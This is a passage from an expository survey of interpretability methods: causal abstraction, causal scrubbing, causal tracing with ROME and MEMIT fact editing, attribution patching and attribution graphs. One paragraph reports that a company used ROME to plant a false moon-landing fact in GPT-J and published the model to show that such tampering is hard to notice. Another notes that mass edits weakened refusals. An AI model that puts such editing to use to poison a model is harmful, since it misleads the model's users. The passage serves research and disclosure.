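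The reply shows that a direction is not wrong just because part of it has no effect. Any particular DAS result could still involve dormant pathways, so researchers still have to check for them.

### When any algorithm fits any network

DAS allows only rotations, but Beckers and Halpern's theory does not require this, and networks may encode some variables in nonlinear ways. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens without the restriction. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves it, provided that

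- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
- every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output; and
- the network has enough layers and neurons for the algorithm's steps to fit in order.

The proof works because an activation that is unique to one input identifies that input. An unrestricted map can therefore assign each activation the value the algorithm's variable should have for that input. After a swap, it can translate the result back into an activation that leads to the required output. The match is perfect, but the map itself performs the algorithm's computation.

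The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights on indirect object identification, in which a model has to complete a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the other person's name. Only the two largest models learned the task. But with nonlinear maps, interchange intervention accuracy was nearly perfect for models of every size while their weights were still random. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map fitted the algorithm to it almost perfectly at every step, including the start. Linear maps came close only once the model had finished training.

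The same argument was made earlier about probes, since a sufficiently powerful probe can also learn a task that the model has not. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks are one possible answer, and Aryaman Arora and colleagues had already adapted them to interventions in 2024. Another is to test on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, accuracy on the new names was low, which suggests that the map had memorized the names it was trained on. They also point out that their theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data.

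A similar problem arises in philosophical debates about what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. If any mapping from physical states to computational states will do, the requirement is too easy to meet. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss these "triviality arguments" and suggest studying which mappings to allow in connection with generalization and prediction. On this view, a good alignment also predicts the effects of interventions on inputs that were not used to find it. This criterion would rule out maps that memorize names, but it sets no limit in advance on how complex a map may be.

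Keeping the maps linear does not solve the whole problem either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried to find an absurd rule in Pythia-1b, that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". No competent model follows this rule, but a model has one direction that distinguishes "man" from "woman" and another that makes plural verbs more likely. A linear map can join the two, so that swapping in a feminine subject makes a plural verb more likely. They found such a map by adding a small linear step in two dimensions to an ordinary rotation. They also proved that such false features can exist for rotations alone, under stricter conditions. Unlike the dormant unit above, both directions can be active in ordinary use, and only the connection between them is false.

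Two further results limit what we can conclude from a good match. Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several different algorithms can fit the same network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement between a network and an algorithm under all corresponding interventions may not reveal where the network represents each variable.

### Causal scrubbing and the indirect object circuit

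AI safety researchers developed closely related methods at about the same time. In December 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues at the non-profit Redwood Research published a method called causal scrubbing. It also replaces activations with those from other inputs, but it chooses replacements that should leave the output unchanged if the hypothesis is true. In the addition example, the base (1, 2, 3) could receive the activation at $L$ from (0, 3, 8), because $x + y$ is 3 in both. The output should still be 6, but it would fall to 5 if $L$ stored only $x$.

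Researchers replace every activation that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with one from a random input, then measure how much of the model's performance remains. If the network computes $x + y$ somewhere else, the replacement will damage the output. An interchange intervention tests whether the output changes as predicted, while causal scrubbing tests whether the output is preserved under all the replacements that the hypothesis permits. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the resampling in Chan's work, activation patching and interchange interventions as the same operation under different names.

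Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, also from Redwood, started from the network instead of from an algorithm. They studied how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects in prompts like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer should be "Mary". Using several kinds of intervention, they traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven classes. In outline, the circuit works like this:

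1. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice.
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from "John", the subject.
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and raise its logit.

Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by three criteria. It is faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole model, complete if it includes every head that contributes, and minimal if it contains no unnecessary heads. The results supported the explanation but also pointed to gaps in it. One difficulty was that other heads took over when the researchers removed the name movers.

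The circuit explains a narrow behaviour that GPT-2 small does not always get right. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model chose the correct name on 79.7 per cent of the paper's prompts. A description of how the model finds the correct name does not necessarily explain why it fails on the rest.

### Benchmarks for circuits and variables

Methods were hard to compare because studies used different models, tasks and scores. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a common benchmark with four tasks and five language models. Its two tracks correspond roughly to the two approaches above.

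In the circuit track, a method ranks a model's components or the connections between them by importance. The benchmark keeps only the highest-ranked ones and measures how well circuits of different sizes reproduce the model's behaviour. The best methods were attribution, which includes gradient estimates of the effects of patching, and mask optimization, which learns what to keep.

In the variable track, a method has to find where a model represents a given variable, and its score depends on whether interventions there change the output as predicted. DAS did best, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. This is a poor result for a tool meant to find more meaningful units, but the comparison favours DAS because it trains on the target variable, whereas sparse autoencoders learn their features without information about it.

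In a public competition later that year, entrants found better circuits by combining several methods and filtering out components whose contributions were unstable (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). In the variable track, nonlinear methods substantially improved results. The results on random Pythia models make this gain hard to interpret, because the nonlinear methods may either have found variables that a rotation misses or have been flexible enough to create the match themselves.

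Sutter, Yao and colleagues investigated this possibility for one of the benchmark's own variables. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and the benchmark includes the hypothesis that language models do too. If a model does, patching the carry from 18 + 11, where there is none, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99 per cent of these sums right, yet rotations had failed to find this variable in it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found it with the slightly more flexible map.

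They then moved activations to many points in the two dimensions the map had found and recorded the model's answers. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, while the answer rose or fell by ten along the other. The two directions lined up for a variable the model does use, whether a subject is singular or plural. Deleting the two dimensions found for the carry lowered accuracy on ordinary sums only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so the model hardly needed them. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that other components may have compensated for the deletion, as happened when the name-mover heads in GPT-2 were deleted.

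## Locating and editing facts in language models

Activation patching changes a language model's computation for a single run. Changing the weights affects every later run, so it could in principle correct facts that a model has learned wrongly or that have gone out of date. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a model recalls a fact, then tried to rewrite it there. They treated a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle".

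### Causal tracing

Their method for finding the place, causal tracing, runs the same prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researcher stores all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings themselves, so the model usually loses the answer.
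3. In the restored run, the subject is still noisy, but the researcher sets the residual stream at one token and one layer back to its clean value. The rest of the network then runs as usual.

Here, the indirect effect of a state is how much the probability of the correct answer rises from the corrupted run to the restored one. If the probability is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the restored run, the noise lowers it by 0.8 and restoring the state raises it by 0.4.

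Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model is about to produce the answer there.

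They then restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers separately, ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention layers only 1.6. In another test, restoring an early state lost its effect when they held the later MLP outputs at their corrupted values. They proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve properties of the subject once the model has processed the subject's full name, and that attention later copies the relevant property to the end of the prompt.

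The noise puts the model in a state that no real text would produce. In 2023, Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda reported that replacing the subject with a different one can point to different components than adding noise does.

### Rewriting one fact

The editing method is called ROME, for rank-one model editing. Mor Geva and colleagues had described each neuron in an MLP layer as a small memory. ROME treats the layer's whole second matrix $W$ as one memory. The input is a key $k$ representing the subject, and the output $Wk$ is a value representing the information the model stores about that subject. Bau had used the same idea in 2020 to change the output of image generators.

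To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME needs a key and a new value. It gets the key $k_*$ by running the subject's name after 50 short random texts and averaging the input to $W$ at the name's last token. It finds the value $v_*$ by gradient descent, searching for an MLP output that makes the model predict "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the building does not turn into something else. Only then does ROME change the weights:

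$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ is the covariance of keys (without subtracting their mean), estimated from Wikipedia text. Among all matrices that send $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$, the edited weight matrix has the smallest squared error on the existing memories.

Suppose that $W$ and $C$ are both the identity matrix, the key is (1, 0) and the new value is (0, 1). The old value was (1, 0), so the difference is (−1, 1), and

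$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The edited key now gives (0, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1) still gives (0, 1), because it is at right angles to the edited key. But the key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with the edited key, so its value changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). A real model has far more keys than dimensions, so every edit changes some other values a little.

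### CounterFact

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements which they compiled for the purpose. An edit should change the answer to the original prompt and to paraphrases of it, but not the answers for similar subjects. The first two columns below give the share of cases in which GPT-2 XL assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one. The third gives the share in which it still assigned a higher probability to the old answer for a similar subject.

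| Method | Original prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with small weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND, a second network that predicts the edit | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Every method other than ROME either failed to generalize or damaged neighbouring facts. After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model edited with ROME called him a physician and left Robert Millikan's field unchanged, while the model edited with MEND moved Millikan to medicine too. The scoring is lenient, though. An edit that raises the new answer's probability to 2 per cent and leaves the old one's at 1 per cent counts as a success, although the model would rarely give either answer. ROME's edits also work in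 only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" require separate edits.

The same methods can plant false information. In 2023, the French company Mithril Security used ROME to make GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The company then uploaded the model to a public repository to show how hard such a change is to notice.

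### Thousands of facts at once

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME to many facts at once. Their method, MEMIT, stacks the new keys into a matrix $K_1$ and computes

$$\Delta = R K_1^{T}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{T})^{-1}$$

where $R$ contains the differences between the wanted and the current values, and $C_0$ is the covariance of existing keys multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly to protect them. MEMIT weighs new facts against old ones, whereas ROME forces the new fact in exactly. In the example above, with $C_0$ equal to the identity, the key (1, 0) would move only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5). MEMIT also divides the change among several layers, from 3 to 8 in GPT-J, so that no single matrix has to change much.

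After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9 per cent on the original prompts, 88.6 on paraphrases and 73.7 on neighbouring subjects. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50 per cent on all three, the score expected from choosing between the two answers at random. Its performance had begun to decline by the 32nd edit. For small numbers of edits, ROME generalized better to paraphrases than MEMIT did.

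### Whether tracing shows where to edit

Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. They found that edits worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, roughly where causal tracing effects peaked, and took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there. But they had compared averages over many facts, while Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) made the comparison for each fact separately in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

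They took 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly and measured the tracing effect for each at several layers. They then edited the facts at the same layers and measured how far each edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. If a fact's tracing effect shows where the model stores it, edits should work better at layers with a large effect. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero.

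Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in edit success each factor could explain:

| Factor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

For many facts, the tracing effect peaked well outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for example in layers 16 to 20, yet editing the usual layers changed these facts too. ROME's average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. Because so few edits failed, there was little variation to predict within a layer, which may partly explain the weak correlations. Since edits worked at almost every layer, a successful edit is also poor evidence that the fact was stored at the edited layer. The results were similar for scores on paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, and for GPT-2 XL.

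Hase and colleagues then made the editing task more like tracing. They tried erasing the correct answer, strengthening it, and forcing the model to give it even when noise was added to the subject. Tracing results predicted editing success best in the last task, which uses the same kind of noisy input as causal tracing. Across all tasks and methods, though, tracing explained at most 3.2 per cent of the variation in editing success beyond that explained by layer choice.

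Hase and colleagues suggested that a transformer accumulates information about a subject over many layers, so a strong change in one layer can override what the others add. On this view, causal tracing shows where the model carries the information during a run, while editing shows where an intervention can change the answer. They credited causal tracing with revealing the role of the subject's last token, but objected to using a successful edit to validate a claim about where a fact is located, or using such a claim to choose where to edit.

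Some later researchers choose the layers by trial instead. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) cites this result as the reason for testing the layers again, and selects layers 2 to 4 for GPT-J rather than MEMIT's 3 to 8.

### Facts that follow from an edit

If someone acquires a new brother, the brother acquires a sibling too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether edited models draw such conclusions. One of their examples gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then

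- name Prince as a sibling of Carminowe;
- give Carminowe's profession when asked for the professions of Prince's siblings;
- include Carminowe among the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince;
- give the same answer for "Prince Roger Nelson";
- remember that Tyka Nelson is also Prince's sibling; and
- leave Prince's mother unchanged.

They counted only edits that had worked on the original fact, and only questions whose answers depended on facts the model already knew. Even so, ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged only 38 to 66 per cent accuracy across the models and sets of facts. When questions used another name for the subject, accuracy was at least 86.8 per cent in every case. It was much lower for logical consequences, especially for well-known subjects. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8 per cent for randomly chosen facts and 5.5 per cent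 for facts about popular subjects, which are connected to many others.

ROME's design explains part of this. The new value appears when the model processes the name "Prince", but a question about Carminowe's siblings produces a different key, which the edit was not meant to change. The failures therefore show that changing one stored association doesn't make the model's related answers consistent with it, but they don't show that ROME edited the wrong place. *ChainEdit* (2025) still describes logical consequences as the most difficult kind of ripple effect, and tries to handle them with explicit logical rules.

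Cohen and colleagues got the best results in their comparison without changing the model's weights. They put the new fact at the start of the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". On the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA, this method scored 29 points higher than ROME on average.

### Collapse under repeated edits

Repeatedly editing a model damages it both gradually and suddenly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), by Akshat Gupta and colleagues at Berkeley, reports that MEMIT edits to GPT-J, made one at a time, gradually eroded earlier edits and other abilities. After about 1,400 edits, the model deteriorated rapidly. With ROME, a single edit could ruin the model at any point. The model then repeated one word endlessly, failed at other tasks, and new edits no longer worked.

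Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced the sudden collapse to the program rather than the method. ROME's formula uses the averaged key $k_*$ throughout, but the published code used the key from the bare prompt, $k_o$, in two of the places:

$$\Delta_{\text{code}} = \frac{(v_* - Wk_o)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_o}$$

The denominator in the correct formula measures a key against itself and is always positive, but the code measures one key against another, so the denominator can come close to zero. If $C$ is the identity and the keys are (1, 0) and (0.1, 0.99), the code divides by 0.1 instead of 1. Gupta and colleagues found that the harmful edits were those with unusually large updates, and that these disappeared when they used the same key everywhere.

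They then made 5,000 edits in a row to GPT-J. The original code scored 62.4 per cent on the edited prompts and 59.1 on paraphrases, and the corrected version scored 97.9 and 96.2. The sudden collapse was therefore not evidence about how models store facts. The gradual damage remained, though, as the corrected version scored only 59.5 per cent on neighbouring subjects, compared with 80.6 when it made each edit on a fresh copy of the model.

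### Editing in 2025 and 2026

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent gradual damage by restricting the directions in which an edit may change the weights. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix $K_0$ and compute a projection $P$ with $PK_0 = 0$. They then replace the update $\Delta$ with $\Delta P$, so that

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

and the values of these keys stay the same. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the key to protect is (0.6, 0.8). An update that respects this restriction and still sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) gives the matrix

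$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.75 \\ 1 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now (0.6, 0.8) keeps its value, but (0, 1), which ROME left unchanged, moves to (0.75, 0.25). With two protected keys in different directions, no edit would be possible. Real keys also fill nearly all directions to some extent, so AlphaEdit treats the directions they hardly use as free to edit.

After 2,000 edits made in batches to an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, AlphaEdit scored 98.9 per cent on the edited prompts, compared with 65.7 for MEMIT. On neighbouring subjects, AlphaEdit scored 67.9 per cent and MEMIT 51.6, both well below the unedited model's 89.5. AlphaEdit's guarantee of preserving existing outputs covers only the sampled keys, and holds only to the extent that the directions it treats as unused are unused.

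Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed most of these results, although their figures for the consistency of the generated text were far lower. When they extended the test to 10,000 edits, performance was stable up to 3,000, the most in the original study, and deteriorated after about 5,000. AlphaEdit's advantage did not carry over uniformly to newer model families such as Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Phi-3, partly because the code makes assumptions about a model's architecture. Large numbers of edits also weakened general language abilities and the model's refusals of unsafe requests, so someone who updates thousands of harmless facts could unintentionally make a model less safe.

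Other researchers have questioned the scores themselves. Many evaluations use teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes this as feeding the model the question together with the correct answer and predicting all the answer's tokens in one pass. If the answer is "Buenos Aires", the model is given "Buenos" when it predicts "Aires". In real use, a wrong first word usually makes the rest of the answer wrong too. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that every method did worse when the model had to generate the answer by itself, and the weakest methods' scores fell the most.

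Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to maintain models. Commercial chatbots often get current facts by searching the web and adding the results to the prompt. This resembles the method that did best in Cohen's comparison, and it leaves the model's other knowledge intact.

### Later work from Bau's group

Bau's group at Northeastern University later applied the 2022 work's methods for locating and editing facts to other subjects. Rohit Gandikota and colleagues used a direct formula for editing weights to remove artistic styles and reduce biases in image generators. Eric Todd and colleagues (2023) used interventions to find how language models represent tasks rather than facts. For example, given the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, early:", a model will usually output "late", although the prompt never mentions opposites.

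To find the heads responsible, Todd and colleagues shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the model could no longer infer the task. They then patched in each attention head's average output from intact prompts and measured how far the correct answer recovered. A small set of heads $A$ had most of the effect. Adding up their average outputs for a task $t$ gives what they called a function vector:

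$$v_t = \sum_{a \in A} \bar{a}_t$$

Adding the vector for opposites to the residual stream on a prompt without examples often made the model give the opposite of the word in the prompt. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences, and adding two of them together sometimes made the model perform a combined task. Like ROME's edits, these results show that a vector is enough to change the output, but they don't rule out that the model can also represent the task in other ways.

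All these experiments require access to a model's activations, and few universities can afford the hardware to run the largest open models. Bau's group therefore leads the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared computing service funded by the US National Science Foundation. Researchers write an intervention on their own computers using the NNsight software library. NDIF runs it on a model already loaded on its servers and returns the results, so several groups can experiment on the same copy at once. This lets groups without such hardware study models as large as Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, but not models whose developers keep the weights private.

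## Gradient attribution applied to internal components

Activation patching requires a separate run of the model for every component tested. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculated in *AtP* that Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. To avoid so many runs, researchers returned to the gradients used to score pixels in saliency maps and applied them to the neurons, heads and features inside a model.

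### Attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, described the basic method, which grew out of a project at Anthropic. It treats the model as if it were linear near the base input. For a component with activation $n$, the estimated effect of patching is

$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(s) - n(b)\big)^{T}\,\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial n}\right|_{n = n(b)}$$

where $b$ is the base input, $s$ the source input and $m$ the measured output. The first factor is the change that patching would make to the activation, and the second is the rate at which the output responds to such a change. The program works as follows:

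1. Run the model on the source input and store every activation.
2. Run it on the base input and store every activation.
3. Run one backward pass from $m$ on the base input, which gives the gradient at every activation.

Each estimate then takes only a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum. If the replacement value is zero, the formula is gradient times input with the sign reversed. Michel and colleagues had ranked attention heads for removal by the size of the same product.

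GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each one at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes about as much compute as four forward passes, because it needs two forward passes and one backward pass, which is equivalent to about two more. Nanda put the speedup at 30,000 times, but called the comparison somewhat unfair because a researcher could patch large groups of heads and positions first and split up only those that matter.

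Attribution patching's estimate can be far off when the output does not respond linearly to the activation. Suppose the metric is $a^2$, and patching changes $a$ from 1 to 3. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at 1 is 2, so attribution patching gives 2 × 2 = 4. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over the path from 1 to 3, which gives 4, and multiplies it by the change of 2 to get the correct effect, 8.

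Nanda found the estimates decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for the whole residual stream, where a patch changes much more. The method also changes one component at a time, so it is poorly suited to studying how several components work together.

Unlike a saliency map, attribution patching estimates the result of an experiment that the researcher can carry out. People disagree about what it means for a pixel to be absent, but a patch specifies exactly which value replaces which. Nanda therefore suggested using the estimates to choose components and then actually patching the top ones. A high estimate for an unimportant component only wastes one run, but a low estimate for an important one is a bigger problem because nobody will test that component.

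### Components that the gradient misses

Kramár and colleagues identified two causes of such misses and corrected for them in a version called AtP\*. The first is saturated attention. If a head attends over two tokens and one scores 8 points higher, the softmax gives that token a weight of 0.9997. A patch that lowers the difference to −2 reduces the weight to 0.12. But the softmax is almost flat at the starting point, so the gradient estimate of the drop is only 0.003. Plain gradients fail on saturated image classifiers for the same reason.

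AtP\* corrects this by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. For a query (the vector that a head compares with each token's key to set its attention weights), the estimate becomes

$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(A_{\text{patched}} - A_{\text{base}}\big)^{T}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial A}$$

where $A$ contains the attention weights. A similar formula covers the keys. Correcting all queries and keys together takes less computation than two runs of the model.

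The second cause is cancellation. A neuron may raise the output by 10 directly and lower it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient estimate of the second effect is 10% too large, the total estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and the neuron drops far down the ranking. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. Blocking the layer responsible for the −9.9 gives an estimate of 10, which raises the average and moves the neuron back up the ranking.

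Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights. Plain attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than alternatives such as patching random groups of components, and the corrections improved it further. The second correction helped less when they averaged over many prompts, since cancellation tends to be specific to one pair of inputs. For whole layers, they recommended considering ordinary patching instead.

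Kramár and colleagues also patched random subsets of the remaining components, because verifying the top estimates cannot reveal what the method has missed. They used the results to calculate an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect missed among those components. This whole approach treats activation patching results as correct, but patching can itself understate a component's role when later components compensate for the change.

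### Integrated gradients in feature circuits

Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to the connections between components. They removed the connections with the smallest estimated effects and reported finding better circuits than earlier automated methods, including those that used real patching.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), by Samuel Marks, Can Rager and colleagues, built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders instead of from neurons or attention heads. The method estimates each feature's effect on the output, keeps those whose effect exceeds a threshold, and then estimates the connections between them. Whatever the autoencoders fail to reconstruct goes into separate error terms.

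For a more accurate estimate, Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients:

$$\hat{I}_{IG}(n) = \big(n(s) - n(b)\big)^{T}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial n}\right|_{n = n(b) + \alpha_k (n(s) - n(b))}$$

The numbers $\alpha_k$ mark $N$ points along the path from the base activation to the source activation. Ten evenly spaced points, starting at the base value, give an estimate of 7.6 for the $a^2$ example. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) uses the method to find what activates a particular feature, and describes this version as taking slightly more computation than the single gradient. The source activation provides a natural baseline, whereas for images the choice of baseline is often arbitrary. But without a second input, the method sets features to zero, which may be an unusual value for some of them.

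Later experiments on Pythia-70M examined how the model chooses between "has" and "have" after phrases like "The secretaries near the cars". About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. These figures somewhat overstate how much the features explain. The circuits included the error terms, which nobody can interpret, and performance collapsed when the error terms in the residual stream were removed. The evaluation also left out the first third of each circuit, where components tend to respond to particular words.

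*Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) used a modified version of the sparse feature circuit method to study how models infer a task from examples in the prompt. Like the original method, it estimated effects with attribution patching.

### Relevance patching

Layer-wise relevance propagation had been developed in Berlin to explain image classifiers. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, used its rules to improve attribution patching. Two of the researchers work in Berlin, and Nanda is a co-author. Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the change in activation but replaces the gradient with a coefficient $\rho$ from the relevance rules:

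$$\hat{I}_{\text{RelP}}(n) = \big(n(s) - n(b)\big)^{T} \rho$$

RelP still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass treats the scaling factor in layer normalization as a constant. In activation functions such as GELU, which GPT-2 uses, it also treats the factor that multiplies the input as a constant. For GELU, this factor is $\Phi(x)$, the share of a standard normal distribution below the input $x$.

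The difference can be large. At $x = -0.75$, the slope of GELU is only 0.0008, so the gradient predicts that raising $x$ to 2 will change the output by 0.002. RelP uses the coefficient $\Phi(-0.75) = 0.227$ and predicts a change of 0.62. The true change is 2.12, so RelP's estimate is still much too low, but it no longer makes the neuron look irrelevant.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with real activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts from the indirect object task. The table gives the correlation with real patching, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

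| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |

The rise from 0.006 to 0.956 is the most striking result but not typical. On GPT-2 Medium, attribution patching already had a correlation of 0.551 for MLP outputs. A few large errors can also greatly lower a correlation, and Nanda had found the gradient especially unreliable for GPT-2 Small's first MLP layer.

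The gains were usually smaller for attention outputs, and RelP did slightly worse than the gradient on GPT-2 Small. The experiments did not use the relevance rule that treats attention weights as constants. On Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, RelP improved every result, but its correlations were only 0.55 to 0.62. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so even a high correlation doesn't mean that the estimated effects are the right size.

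RelP produced feature circuits for the choice between singular and plural verbs in Pythia-70M that were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, and it used less computation. Its main practical disadvantage is that researchers have to choose suitable rules for each model architecture.

### Anthropic's attribution graphs

Another option is to change the model so that the gradient is exact. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this with transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing its own input. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

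Replacing the MLP layers with these features gives only a rough copy of the model. For an 18-layer test model, the best copy chose the same next token on half of the test prompts. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the copy's errors back in as constants. They also hold two other things constant at their values for that prompt:

- the attention weights of every head; and
- the denominators in layer normalization.

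The adjusted copy now gives exactly the model's output on this prompt, and each feature's input is a linear function of the activations of earlier features. An attribution graph draws these influences as arrows. The arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the gradient of the input to $t$ with respect to $a_s$. If two features with activations of 2 and 4 have gradients of 1.5 and −0.5, their arrows have strengths of 3 and −2, and together they contribute 1.

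This is gradient times input again. It treats as constants the same two quantities that Ali and colleagues did in their relevance rules for transformers. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input, much as relevance adds up in each layer. For MLP layers, it uses a trained transcoder instead of a rule.

Like the relevance rules, a graph shows what a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It does not show that the model found the name by attending to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt", as an induction head does. For a multiple-choice question, the graph also does not show how the model determined which option was correct.

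### Checking the graphs by intervention

An attribution graph describes the copy, and the original model may compute the same output differently. Ameisen and colleagues therefore change features in the original model and check whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Haiku contained one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, as the graph predicted, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. But reversing the features for a number ending in 9 produced 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6, so the first result may be partly a coincidence.

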